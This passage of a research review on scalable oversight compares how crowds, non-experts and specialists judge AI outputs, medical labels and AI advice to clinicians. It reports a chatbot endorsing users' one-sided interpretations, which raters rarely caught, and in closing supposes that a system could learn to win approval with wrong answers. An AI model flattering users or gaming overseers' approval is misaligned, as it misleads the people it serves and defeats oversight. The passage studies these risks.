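The experts' standard isn't always the right one. In another collection, the crowd and the experts answered nine questions about things like how understood or cared for a reply would make the person feel. The people who had shared their problems had answered similar questions themselves. On six of the nine, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that both groups may simply have been too generous. Still, someone's own report is evidence about whether they felt understood, while an expert may be better placed to judge whether a reply followed good practice. The three experts also co-wrote the study, and one had trained with another, so other experts might have agreed less with each other.

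### Missing when a chatbot takes the user's side

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It distinguished three things a reply can do. If someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care about them, a reply can soothe ("that sounds disappointing"), reframe ("she may have had a hard week") or endorse the person's interpretation ("you're right, she was being selfish").

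Two clinically trained raters judged 60 replies. In a separate experiment, 94 American adults judged 90 replies, including those 60, with about three people rating each reply. The study reports weighted kappa for the experts but the intraclass correlation for the lay raters. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, rather than from differences between raters or chance.

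| Behaviour | Expert with expert (weighted kappa) | Lay rater with lay rater (intraclass correlation) | Lay average with expert average (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

A table in the paper gives slightly lower lay figures of 0.27 for soothing and 0.26 for reframing. The experts were probably much more consistent than the lay raters, but subtracting one group's figures from the other's would not meaningfully measure the gap, because the statistics and the sets of replies differ. Both groups were least consistent when judging endorsement.

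The results for endorsement, in the last column, are more encouraging for lay raters. Their average agreed with the experts' average about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. This doesn't mean that one lay rater is as good as one expert, because averaging had removed some of the noise from both groups' ratings.

Lay raters did worse when they only had to say whether a behaviour was present. Of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts marked, the lay majority caught 18 (60%). When both experts said a form of endorsement was absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters were therefore much more likely to miss endorsement than to report it where there was none.

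Whether a larger panel would help depends on whether raters miss the same instances. If each person independently had a 57% chance of noticing any instance, a majority of three would catch about 60%, and more raters would gradually raise that figure. But if almost everyone missed the same 12 instances, adding raters would not help. The low agreement among lay raters suggests that at least some of their errors were unrelated, but 30 instances are too few to tell which explanation is right.

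Lay raters' overall opinions of the replies would not have revealed the problem either. GPT-5.6 endorsed people's interpretations more when told to answer as a close friend than when told to answer as a therapist, but raters found the two versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Training on such ratings would therefore do little to discourage endorsement. Endorsement can be appropriate, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly, so not every missed case was a bad reply.

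### Texts that divide specialists

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a campaign message attacked the opponent. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, labelled the texts using written instructions. So did 13 language models and, for a smaller selection of texts, 165 crowdworkers.

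The researchers also recruited five specialists with PhDs for two of the tasks. Two judged whether UN speeches treated climate change as a security issue, and three judged whether conditions on World Bank loans concerned fiscal policy. For each task, the specialists labelled the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave a text the same label, and how often each group's labels matched the specialists'.

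| Group | Same group, models agreed | Same group, models disagreed | With specialists, models agreed | With specialists, models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 93% | 60% | – | – |
| PhD students | 93% | 60% | 90% | 56% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% | 90% | 56% |
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% | 68% | 66% |

The specialists agreed only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance on the texts that divided the models. The attentive non-experts had exactly the same agreement rates as the specialists. The gap between the models' two figures means little, because the researchers chose the texts according to how much the models agreed.

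Crowdworkers often disagreed with one another even on the texts that everyone else found clear, which suggests noise in their labels. On the texts that divided the models, they matched the specialists more often than the students or the models did, but this could easily be chance because each half of the comparison had only 20 texts.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that many disagreements come from ambiguous texts or instructions, so a model that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. To test this, they rewrote the instructions for a task about whether Cold War advisers had discussed an adversary's domestic politics, giving clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three students, measured by a statistic similar to kappa, rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

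The students had written the new instructions themselves and were labelling the same texts again, so familiarity may have helped. But most of the recent models also agreed more with the students under the new instructions, which familiarity can't explain. So the clearer instructions probably resolved some of the disagreement.

A text can still have a right answer when specialists disagree about it, just as a hard physics problem can. Their disagreement shows only that expertise didn't settle these cases under the instructions they had.

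### Using experts as the reference

These different kinds of disagreement affect what an overseer's score against an expert reference means.

Experts make random errors too, and these make overseers look worse than they are. Suppose an overseer is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and the reference comes from one expert who is right about 90%, with unrelated errors. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

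0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The overseer's measured accuracy is then 74%. If the reference is instead the majority of three such experts, it is right 97.2% of the time and the measured accuracy rises to 78.3%. Errors in the reference also shrink the measured oversight gain, so with the single expert, a true gain of 8 points would appear as 6.4.

Non-experts can sometimes expose these errors. In Snow and colleagues' task about the word "president", the workers' majority vote differed from the expert label on only one of 177 passages. The expert label described the president of Egypt as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers rejected that label, and the researchers found that they were right. A strong vote against an expert label is a good reason to check it, though not to overrule it, since the workers may share a misunderstanding.

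Such checks are harder when the reference labels come from one person. In Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, 24 linguistics students classified how speakers in TED talks expressed feelings and opinions. The reference was a senior researcher's labels for 440 sentences. The models matched these labels better than the students' labels, and the students did not reach high agreement. But without a second expert, nobody can tell how much of the students' disagreement with the reference came from their errors and how much from the researcher's way of reading the sentences.

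The expert reference is most useful where laypeople share a bias, because it can reveal mistakes even when the lay panel is unanimous. Separate scores for good and bad answers would also show whether laypeople are too generous. But researchers have to decide in advance that the experts' standard is the one they want.

When experts disagree, scoring overseers against one expert's answers can count a reasonable judgment as an error. If two specialists agree on 60% of a set of texts, an overseer who agrees with one of them on 60% has done as well as the other specialist. Researchers could have several experts judge every item independently and report results separately for the items they disagree on. Leaving these items out would make the reference answers more reliable, but would also remove many of the judgments that are hardest to oversee.

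Nakamura and colleagues suggest keeping ambiguous texts in an analysis by calculating the result twice, with all of them counted one way and then the other. The same method gives a range for an overseer's accuracy. Suppose experts agree on 80 of 100 answers, and an overseer matches them on 64 of those, an accuracy of 80%. Over all 100 answers, the overseer's accuracy is between 64%, if every judgment on the other 20 was wrong, and 84%, if every one was right.

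## Crowdworkers and experts labelling medical data

Developers who train AI to read medical images need thousands of labelled examples, but specialists are busy and expensive. For *WBCAtt+* (2026), a collection of white blood cell images, researchers paid medical students an average of 0.17 Singapore dollars per image because they couldn't afford pathologists. Such projects help show which parts of a specialist's work other people can do. However, their "non-experts" range from anonymous online workers to people with medical degrees.

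### Finding, outlining and naming cells

Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022), in *NuCLS*, asked 32 medical students and graduates and seven pathologists to find the cell nuclei in microscope images of breast tumours and label each by cell type. The types included tumour cells, immune cells and fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells). Members of both groups independently labelled some of the same images, and the pathologists' pooled labels served as the expert reference.

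The non-pathologists found nuclei about as well as the pathologists did. Their average precision, which rewards finding real nuclei and penalises false marks, was 0.68 out of 1. They scored 0.93 at naming the types of nuclei, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but common types dominate that score because it counts every nucleus equally. The score fell to 0.75 when each type had equal weight.

In a hypothetical example, someone who correctly names 95% of 90 tumour cells and 40% of 10 rare cells is right about 89.5% of all the cells, but their average accuracy across the two types is only 67.5%.

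Participants disagreed more about where the nuclei were than about what type they were. At least 16 non-pathologists found 53.3% of the immune cells, which stain darkly and cluster together, but only 21.4% of the fibroblasts, which are paler and more scattered. When the types were grouped into broad classes, agreement on type, measured by a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.66 among the pathologists and 0.60 among the non-pathologists.

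An algorithm did nearly all of the outlining. It suggested an outline for each nucleus, and participants clicked on it if it looked right or drew a simple box if it didn't. The outlines they approved overlapped well with those a senior pathologist had traced by hand, scoring 0.85 out of 1. This shows that medical students can recognise a good outline, but it doesn't show whether they can draw one.

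### Correcting an algorithm's labels

The algorithm also suggested a type for each nucleus. With these suggestions, the non-pathologists' pooled score for naming types rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Some of the improvement may have come from pathologists' knowledge, because the algorithm had learned from maps of tissue regions that a pathologist had corrected. Practice may also have helped, because participants had first labelled the images without suggestions.

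In *Fooling the Crowd with Deep Learning-based Methods*, Marzahl, Aubreville and colleagues (2019) planted errors in an algorithm's labels to see which ones people would correct. Participants had to find cells in fluid from horses' lungs and grade each from 0 to 4 by its iron content, a sign of earlier bleeding. The 20 participants ranged from computer scientists and chemists to experienced veterinary pathologists. Each labelled 20 images twice, once from scratch and once by correcting the algorithm's labels.

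Participants restored 74% of the cells that the researchers had deleted and fixed 86% of errors such as duplicate marks. But where the researchers had raised a cell's grade by one step, participants left 67% of the wrong grades unchanged. Spotting a wrong grade, unlike spotting a missing label, requires knowing what the right grade looks like. The software's coloured overlay may also have made grading harder by changing how the cells looked. Performance did not obviously differ between the four experience groups.

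Correcting the algorithm raised participants' average accuracy from 67% to 74%, while the algorithm alone scored 86%. That suggests an oversight gain of minus 12 points, but the planted errors may make this comparison unfair. The researchers had raised every grade on five of the 20 images. If the 86% describes the algorithm's original labels and the images had similar numbers of cells, someone who accepted every label would have scored only about 65%:

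0.75 × 86% + 0.25 × 0% ≈ 65%

Correcting a third of the raised grades would add about 8 points, for a total of 73%. This is close to the 74% that participants scored, so they could have reached their score by correcting that third and accepting almost all the rest of the grades they were shown.

Agreement between participants (kappa) rose from 0.51 to 0.71 when they corrected the algorithm's suggested labels. This is not good evidence that the labels improved, because participants who start from the same suggestions can agree by accepting the same mistakes.

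### Lung scans and skin lesions

*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether users of a phone app could match specialists at reading lung ultrasound clips. Users looked for B-lines, bright streaks that are a sign of lung congestion, and classified each clip as having no streaks, separate streaks or merged streaks. Six experts labelled the same 198 test clips, and their majority verdict was the reference answer.

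Individual users reached an accuracy of 80–81% with practice. The table compares the crowd's pooled answers with the average score of a single expert.

| Clips | Single expert | Pooled crowd |
|---|---|---|
| All 198 | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| No streaks (138) | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Separate streaks (36) | 63.9% | 50.0% |
| Merged streaks (24) | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Average of the three types | 78.2% | 76.1% |

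The crowd's overall lead is small enough to be due to chance. But each expert also voted on the reference, which raised the experts' scores. When Duggan and colleagues compared each expert with the majority of the other five, the average expert scored 80.8% and the crowd 87.4%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

But someone who answered "no streaks" for every clip would have scored 70%, and the crowd's whole advantage came from clips without streaks. Of the crowd's 24 disagreements with the reference, 18 were on clips with separate streaks. The crowd may therefore be worse than experts at recognising subtler signs of disease, although 36 clips are too few to be sure.

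About 45% of the users reported medical experience, and they supplied 65% of the opinions that counted towards the pooled answers. People from Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, co-wrote the study.

*Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023), which also had co-authors from Centaur Labs, used the same app to collect labels for magnified images of skin lesions. Experts had first labelled 31 detailed features, but they agreed so poorly that the researchers merged the features into nine groups and gave the crowd only six. The crowd therefore never attempted many of the distinctions on which the experts had disagreed.

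The crowd and a separate group of dermatologists often had trouble with the same ones among the remaining features. Median agreement (kappa) on blood vessels was 0.80 between crowd members and 0.79 between dermatologists. On globules, it was 0.39 and 0.52 respectively. Globules are round spots more than 0.1 mm across, and they are hard to tell apart from dots, which are smaller, when the image has no scale.

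Crowd members agreed less with the dermatologists' pooled verdict on vessels (0.73) than the members of either group agreed among themselves. The app's tutorial left out several kinds of vessel, so the crowd may have shared a slightly different idea of what to look for than the dermatologists had.

### Clinical text

Some medical documents state the answer outright, so labelling them takes careful reading more than medical knowledge. *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* describes an earlier study in which Mechanical Turk workers judged, with more than 95% accuracy, whether a drug was meant to treat a disease mentioned on its label. That task is much narrower than judging whether the drug suits a particular patient, as in the clarithromycin and warfarin example.

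Crowds can also be useful when their individual labels are worse than an expert's. Kentley and colleagues describe a project in which experts took six months to label 340 sentences from radiology reports, while crowdworkers labelled 717 in under two days for less than $600. An algorithm trained on the crowd's labels did better than one trained on the experts' because it had more examples. Developers can therefore make up for worse labels by collecting more of them, but an overseer who has to approve one particular answer can't make up for a mistake that way.

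### Visible features or diagnosis

These results suggest that non-experts can label what they can see but struggle with diagnosis. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *CleanPatrick* by asking different questions about one collection of 16,577 skin photographs. The 933 workers, who came from a platform that screens people for medical knowledge, judged whether a photograph showed a skin condition at all, whether two photographs were near-duplicates, and whether the diagnosis attached to a photograph was clearly wrong.

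Workers agreed with each other less about wrong diagnoses than about the other two questions. This fits the idea, though some photographs may not contain enough information for anyone to diagnose the condition.

Other results don't fit. Kentley and colleagues mention a project in which South Korean students, after three hours of training, were about as accurate as experts at diagnosing malaria in red blood cells. *A Review on the Applications of Crowdsourcing in Human Pathology* (2017) describes a crowd without medical training that distinguished bladder cancer from benign tissue with 92% accuracy. The review reports the same crowd's accuracy on visible features, such as cell borders and blood vessels, only as above 70%. But the bladder study used just 12 video sequences, nine of which showed cancer, so answering "cancer" every time would have scored 75%.

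The systematic review *The application of crowdsourcing approaches to cancer research* found mixed results. In one project, volunteers were about as accurate as pathologists at identifying cancer cells in samples from 6,378 patients. In another, a crowd could not outperform professionals at identifying malignant breast cancer in 569 biopsy images. But experts worked faster and more reliably on images that the crowd had already marked.

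A better explanation may be that non-experts do well when a few examples can teach them what to look for, whether or not the label is a diagnosis. A few examples are probably enough for malaria parasites, which are visible inside the infected cell. They may not be enough for rare cell types, because learners see so few of them. This would also explain the results for naming nuclei, although the rare types may just have been harder to recognise.

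### How far specialists disagree

Specialists also find some labels much harder than others. In *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides*, five pathologists independently marked cells in images of stomach cancer. Each pair of pathologists received an agreement score from 0 (no marked cells in common) to 1 (exactly the same cells). The average was 0.74 for finding any tumour cell but only 0.42 when they also had to agree on its type. Non-experts' difficulty with naming cells may therefore come partly from the images rather than from a lack of training.

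Agreement among experts also varies widely between tasks. In *Finding Holes*, nine pathologists looked for a particular growth pattern in prostate cancer, and their individual average kappas with the others ranged from 0.35 to 0.62. In *MammoExpert* (2026), three radiologists reading mammograms reached 0.82. The six lung ultrasound experts were unanimous on only 52.5% of the test clips.

Labels in public datasets can be even worse. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels on 120 images from two widely used datasets. Software had extracted these labels from written reports, and each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of them.

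### What experts contribute to a crowd's labels

Projects that get good labels from a crowd usually combine several kinds of quality control, and most of them depend on experts:

1. **Training examples.** Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, taught 400 Mechanical Turk workers to recognise blast cells, which can indicate leukaemia. Workers studied 16 screens of four labelled images, then practised on 24 more with feedback. The labels came from three specialists, and the researchers kept only images on which all three agreed. Novices reach about 65% accuracy on this task with minimal training.
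2. **Qualification tests.** Kentley and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who scored below 83% on a set of test images. Experts had supplied the correct answers.
3. **Hidden items with known answers.** Duggan and colleagues mixed expert-labelled clips in with the others. A user's opinion counted only if they had been right on at least 80% of the last 50 clips with known answers. About two thirds of all opinions failed this test.
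4. **Repeated labels.** Several people label each item, which requires no expert. Seven opinions per clip were nearly as good as the full crowd for lung scans, and gains tailed off after six people per image for nuclei.
5. **Weighted pooling.** As with language labels, researchers need items that experts have labelled to weight workers by past accuracy or correct their habits. Epping and colleagues set aside 60 such images.
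6. **Expert review.** In *The Feasibility of One-Stage Instance Segmentation for Detecting Oral Potentially Malignant Disorders*, three specialists trained three non-specialists to outline mouth lesions, then checked the results and sent back inaccurate ones. Duggan and colleagues suggest sending experts only the items that divide the crowd. When at least 80% of the crowd's opinions agreed, the pooled answer matched the experts' 96% of the time.

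The correction used by Epping and colleagues shows how experts' knowledge can enter through a formula. A worker states a probability p that a cell is a blast cell, and the researchers replace it with a corrected probability q:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The researchers fit α and β separately for each worker. An α between 0 and 1 moves an overconfident worker's answers towards 50%, and β corrects a tendency to favour one answer. With α at 0.5 and β at zero, a stated 80% becomes 67%. Without the expert labels, they would not know which workers were overconfident.

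This help is not allowed in the inner loop of a sandwiching study. Researchers could still collect repeated labels and weight workers by how well they agree with one another. Amgad and colleagues used such a method to pool labels within each group. It starts by treating everyone as equally reliable and estimating the most likely labels. It then re-estimates each person's reliability from how well their labels match those estimates, and repeats the process.

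Like majority voting, this method can fail when people share a mistake. If three of five workers mistake a rare cell for a common one, the method will tend to treat their answer as correct and mark down the two workers who were right. The app that Kentley and colleagues describe has a similar risk, though they don't name it. It can turn images on which users agree into an answer key for other users, so if the first users share a mistake, the rest will learn it from the app.

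A developer who needs thousands of labels may need only a little expert help. The six lung ultrasound experts spent an average of 1.7 hours each, or about ten hours in total, labelling the training and test clips. But their labels provided the feedback that users learned from and the standard for deciding whose opinions counted.

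## How the overseer's background changes the result

Researchers call anonymous online workers, medical students and scientists with doctorates in other subjects "non-experts", though these groups may make very different overseers. For a question about how to stop language models inventing citations, a novelist would be a layperson, and a physicist would be an adjacent-domain expert, someone with advanced training in a different field. A computer scientist who studies image recognition would be a near-expert, someone who works in the right field but not on that topic. A researcher who studies invented citations would be a specialist.

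### Laypeople or adjacent-domain experts

A physicist may be better than a novelist at finding and reading research papers. The physicist may also notice when an experiment has no control group or a quantity is implausibly large, but they still lack the concepts of the field they are judging. In the clarithromycin and warfarin example, a physicist could check the dose without considering whether the two drugs interact.

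A doctorate doesn't guarantee skill at searching the web. Historians with doctorates did worse than fact checkers at judging unfamiliar websites. The non-experts who scored only 34% on GPQA with full web access had PhDs in other fields or were working towards them.

In Collins's second test of his knowledge of gravitational waves, two physicists from other fields and two social scientists with no connection to the field judged the same items. One of the physicists clearly preferred the specialists' answers, but the other three judges did not. The comparison is very small, so this is only a hint that scientific training helps.

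A larger study could give the same questions to all three groups. Suppose laypeople scored 35%, adjacent-domain experts 50% and specialists 85%. About 15 of the 50 points between laypeople and specialists would then come from things that adjacent-domain experts also have, such as general scientific training, and the other 35 from knowledge of the field. Without the middle group, researchers would attribute all 50 points to specialist knowledge.

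The choice between laypeople and adjacent-domain experts depends on whom the participants stand in for. The people who check an advanced system's scientific work will probably be highly trained, so adjacent-domain experts resemble them more closely. Laypeople are better for studying products that the public uses, such as medical chatbots. They are also cheaper to recruit, which allows larger samples. Adjacent-domain experts may know the answers to some questions, so researchers need to check that these experts do worse than the model.

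### Near-experts and deep experts

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared near-experts with specialists, whom they call deep experts, as judges of long reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions, mostly in computer science. They also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the reports and measured how often it agreed with the human judges.

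They hired five people through the freelancing website Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. Mostly the same people took part in both halves of the study:

- In the near-expert half, the four computer scientists sorted existing questions by whether they were within, near or outside their expertise. Each then judged reports on five questions that were not outside it. The researchers gave priority to questions within a person's expertise, so "near-expert" is a loose label.
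- In the deep-expert half, all five people wrote five new questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. They then judged the reports that answered their own questions.

Participants read three reports per question. They marked irrelevant paragraphs, rated how much of the expected answer each report covered and checked some of the citations. The researchers used these judgments to work out which report in each pair was better on each measure, or whether the two tied. The table shows how often the model reached the same result and the correlation between the two sets of results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

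| Measure | Agreement, near-experts | Agreement, deep experts | Correlation, near-experts | Correlation, deep experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs that address the question | 43.3% | 54.7% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Coverage of the expected answer | 58.3% | 60.0% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Claims that citations fully support | 63.3% | 53.3% | 0.59 | 0.43 |
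| Average of the four measures | 66.7% | 58.7% | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Hwang and colleagues emphasise that agreement on relevance rose from 43.3% to 54.7%, which they take as a sign that deep expertise matters most for judging relevance. But the correlation for relevance fell slightly, and agreement on the average of all four measures fell by 8 points. The rise in agreement on relevance, from 26 of 60 comparisons to 41 of 75, could easily be due to chance, and the other changes in agreement are even smaller.

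The correlations were lower for deep experts on every measure. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judges more like a near-expert than a deep expert. This is plausible, but the two halves also differed in other ways. People who write a question know what they hoped to learn from the answer, which the model can't know, so authorship could have lowered the correlations even if expertise made no difference. The mathematician took part only in the deep-expert half. The researchers also had to replace one of the AI systems, Elicit, whose reports people and the model had often disagreed about. That should have made agreement easier in the deep-expert half and may have contributed to the rise for relevance.

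In a follow-up, participants reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the model about whether a passage was relevant. They saw the model's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their own answer, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective.

They kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time in both halves. They switched to the model's answer more often on the near-expert questions and called the difference between the answers subjective more often on their own questions. A gap this large between the halves would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.004) if the 151 cases were independent, but the cases came from at most five people.

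This fits the idea that people defer more outside their own specialty. But nobody had verified which passages were relevant, so the switches could also have been corrections. For example, a near-expert may not see why a technical detail matters until the model explains it.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Studies of clinicians can separate corrections from mistakes because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed the same eight chest X-rays. The non-radiologists often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Everyone received correct advice on six cases and incorrect advice on two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI.

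Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases that came with incorrect advice, compared with 42% of the other physicians. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were no more or less accurate. Asking overseers how much they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how much they rely on it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

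*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents, ten in their first three years and ten in their last two. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports and recommended what to do next. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was wrong about half the time.

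| Study | Participants | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% |
| | Other physicians | about 75% | about 38% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
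| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The first two rows are estimates from other published figures. For example, on the two cases where radiologists were given wrong advice, 28% got both right, 28% got both wrong and the remaining 44% must have got one right, so their average accuracy was 50%.

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, all three experience groups scored about 80% when the advice was correct, so a test with only correct advice would have shown almost no difference between beginners and veterans. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced.

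In the X-ray study, by contrast, wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by about 40 points. Radiologists still ended up more accurate, mainly because their extra training had made them better at the task to begin with. That training did not clearly make them more resistant to bad advice.

In the breast-imaging study, early-stage residents made the right recommendation in 92% of cancer cases when the AI estimate was correct and 48% when it was wrong. Advanced residents hardly lost any accuracy. This may partly reflect the task, since the residents read descriptions of the findings and didn't have to interpret images. The patients were also fictional, so two radiologists decided the correct answers by consensus.

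Neither this study nor the X-ray study tested anyone without advice, so some people may have made the same mistakes anyway. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans once with AI and once without. In ten of the scans, the AI marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm. Without the AI, the inexperienced radiologists were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of their readings of these vessels, but with it this fell to 23%. For the very experienced radiologists, the figure was 63% both with and without the AI.

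But the inexperienced group also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it, while the other two groups found at least 94% without it. Each group had only three radiologists, so these differences could depend heavily on individuals.

Less experienced clinicians may also be worse at accepting correct advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice misled medical students the most and doctors with at least 11 years' experience the least. The students were also the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They were therefore poor at judging when to trust the AI, and a general warning to trust it less would not have fixed that.

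Other studies found no such pattern. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammography, found no significant link between experience and errors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI. Of these, seventeen compared how much AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts. Nine found similar improvements for both groups, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more.

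Jackson and colleagues suggest that experience mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice. Accepting more advice helps when the AI is better than the clinician and harms when it is worse, so the same tendency can produce opposite results in different studies. But only five of ten studies found that experts followed the AI less often, and the other five found no clear relationship. Their review covers only health professionals, so it can't show whether the pattern extends to laypeople.

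The kind of help may matter too. A later study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gave only correct advice and marked the relevant part of the X-ray for some participants. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency physicians and by 3.4 points among radiologists. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the two increases are too similar to show that one group benefited more. Marks might also make wrong advice more convincing.

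### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking each specialist only about their own field when no single specialist can answer the whole question. Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, each from a different branch of medicine. The researchers choose one specialist at random, such as a cardiologist, and ask whether the patient has the heart disease. A "yes" identifies the disease, while a "no" rules one out.

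A set of ruled-out options is enough to estimate how accurate a model is. Let K be the number of options, A the model's accuracy and q how often the model picks an option that a specialist has ruled out. When the model is right, it never picks the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that this is the ruled-out one is 1 in K − 1. Therefore:

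q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

If a model picks the ruled-out option on 10% of four-option questions (q = 0.10), its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10 = 70%. The paper's main formula instead uses the share of answers that avoid that option, 0.90, and also gives 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 70%.

Ruling out an option gives less information than knowing the answer. To estimate a model's accuracy equally precisely, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options for each known answer, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. This is about 3.9 for a model that gets 70% of four-option questions right, and 71 for one that gets 20% of 16-option questions right. The researchers had this problem when they tested a model on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries.

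Including the "yes" answers makes the estimate of a model's accuracy more precise. If specialists answer 400 four-option questions, about 100 of their answers will be "yes" and 300 will be "no". For a model that is 70% accurate, combining both kinds gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points if the correct answers to all 400 questions were known.

The formula depends on specialists being equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If they choose which option to reject, they will probably choose an obviously wrong one, which the model also avoids. If the 70% accurate model picks the ruled-out option 3% of the time instead of 10%, the formula estimates the model's accuracy at 91%. If specialists instead reject the most tempting wrong option and the model picks it 18% of the time, the estimate falls to 46%.

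Choosing the specialist at random prevents an overestimate only if every specialist chosen answers. A cardiologist may decline to answer when the heart disease offered as a diagnosis is wrong but plausible. The remaining rejections would then mostly be of options that are easy to rule out, and the estimate would again be too high.

Specialists can also reject the right answer. If 5% of the ruled-out options are correct, the 70%-accurate model will pick those 70% of the time. Then q is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.13, and the estimate drops to 61%. The paper acknowledges that biased or uncertain answers and overlapping fields could cause problems, and points to existing methods for handling some of them.

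The researchers generated the rejections from answer keys, so the experiments did not test how often real specialists make such mistakes. With 300 rejections per run, the estimates for medical exam questions averaged 92.67%, compared with 92.66% measured with the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options per question, the average was 77% compared with 78%, but the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. These results confirm that the formula works when its assumption holds.

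The method estimates a model's average accuracy but doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. To approve one answer, overseers would need specialists to rule out all the others, and the list would have to include the right answer.

### What to record about overseers

A study that calls its participants "non-experts" and gives no further detail leaves readers unable to tell which of these results apply. Researchers should record at least the following:

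- **Field.** How close each participant's field is to each question, since the same person can be a near-expert on one and a deep expert on another. Asking participants to sort the questions, as Hwang and colleagues did, is a simple way to find out.
- **Training.** Qualifications, years of practice and experience of the particular task. A category as broad as "medical experience" may have hidden a real effect in Recchia and colleagues' study.
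- **Unassisted accuracy.** Scores without the model, preferably on separate questions of similar difficulty. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together.
- **Search skill.** Scores on questions that participants can't answer from memory but could answer with a good web search. This would show whether an adjacent-domain expert's advantage comes from scientific training or from being better at looking things up.
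- **Pay and time.** The hourly rate, any bonus for accuracy and the time spent on each item. Hwang and colleagues paid an average of $31 an hour, and judging three reports in detail took about 90 minutes. Someone who earns a small fixed fee per item has a reason to accept the model's answer without checking it.
- **Exclusions.** How many people the researchers removed, why, whether they set the rule in advance and what the results are with everyone included. Bowman and colleagues' exclusion of two high scorers shows how much this can matter in a small study.

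## What the expertise gap leaves out

Results from experiments with non-expert overseers might not apply to humans overseeing superhuman AI. A superhuman system might rely on ideas no human has had, or training might have taught it to win approval with wrong answers. Much of its work would also have no known correct answers to check it against. These differences would make oversight harder than the experiments suggest. But the overseers would probably be trained specialists, which should make oversight easier.

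### Ideas nobody has had

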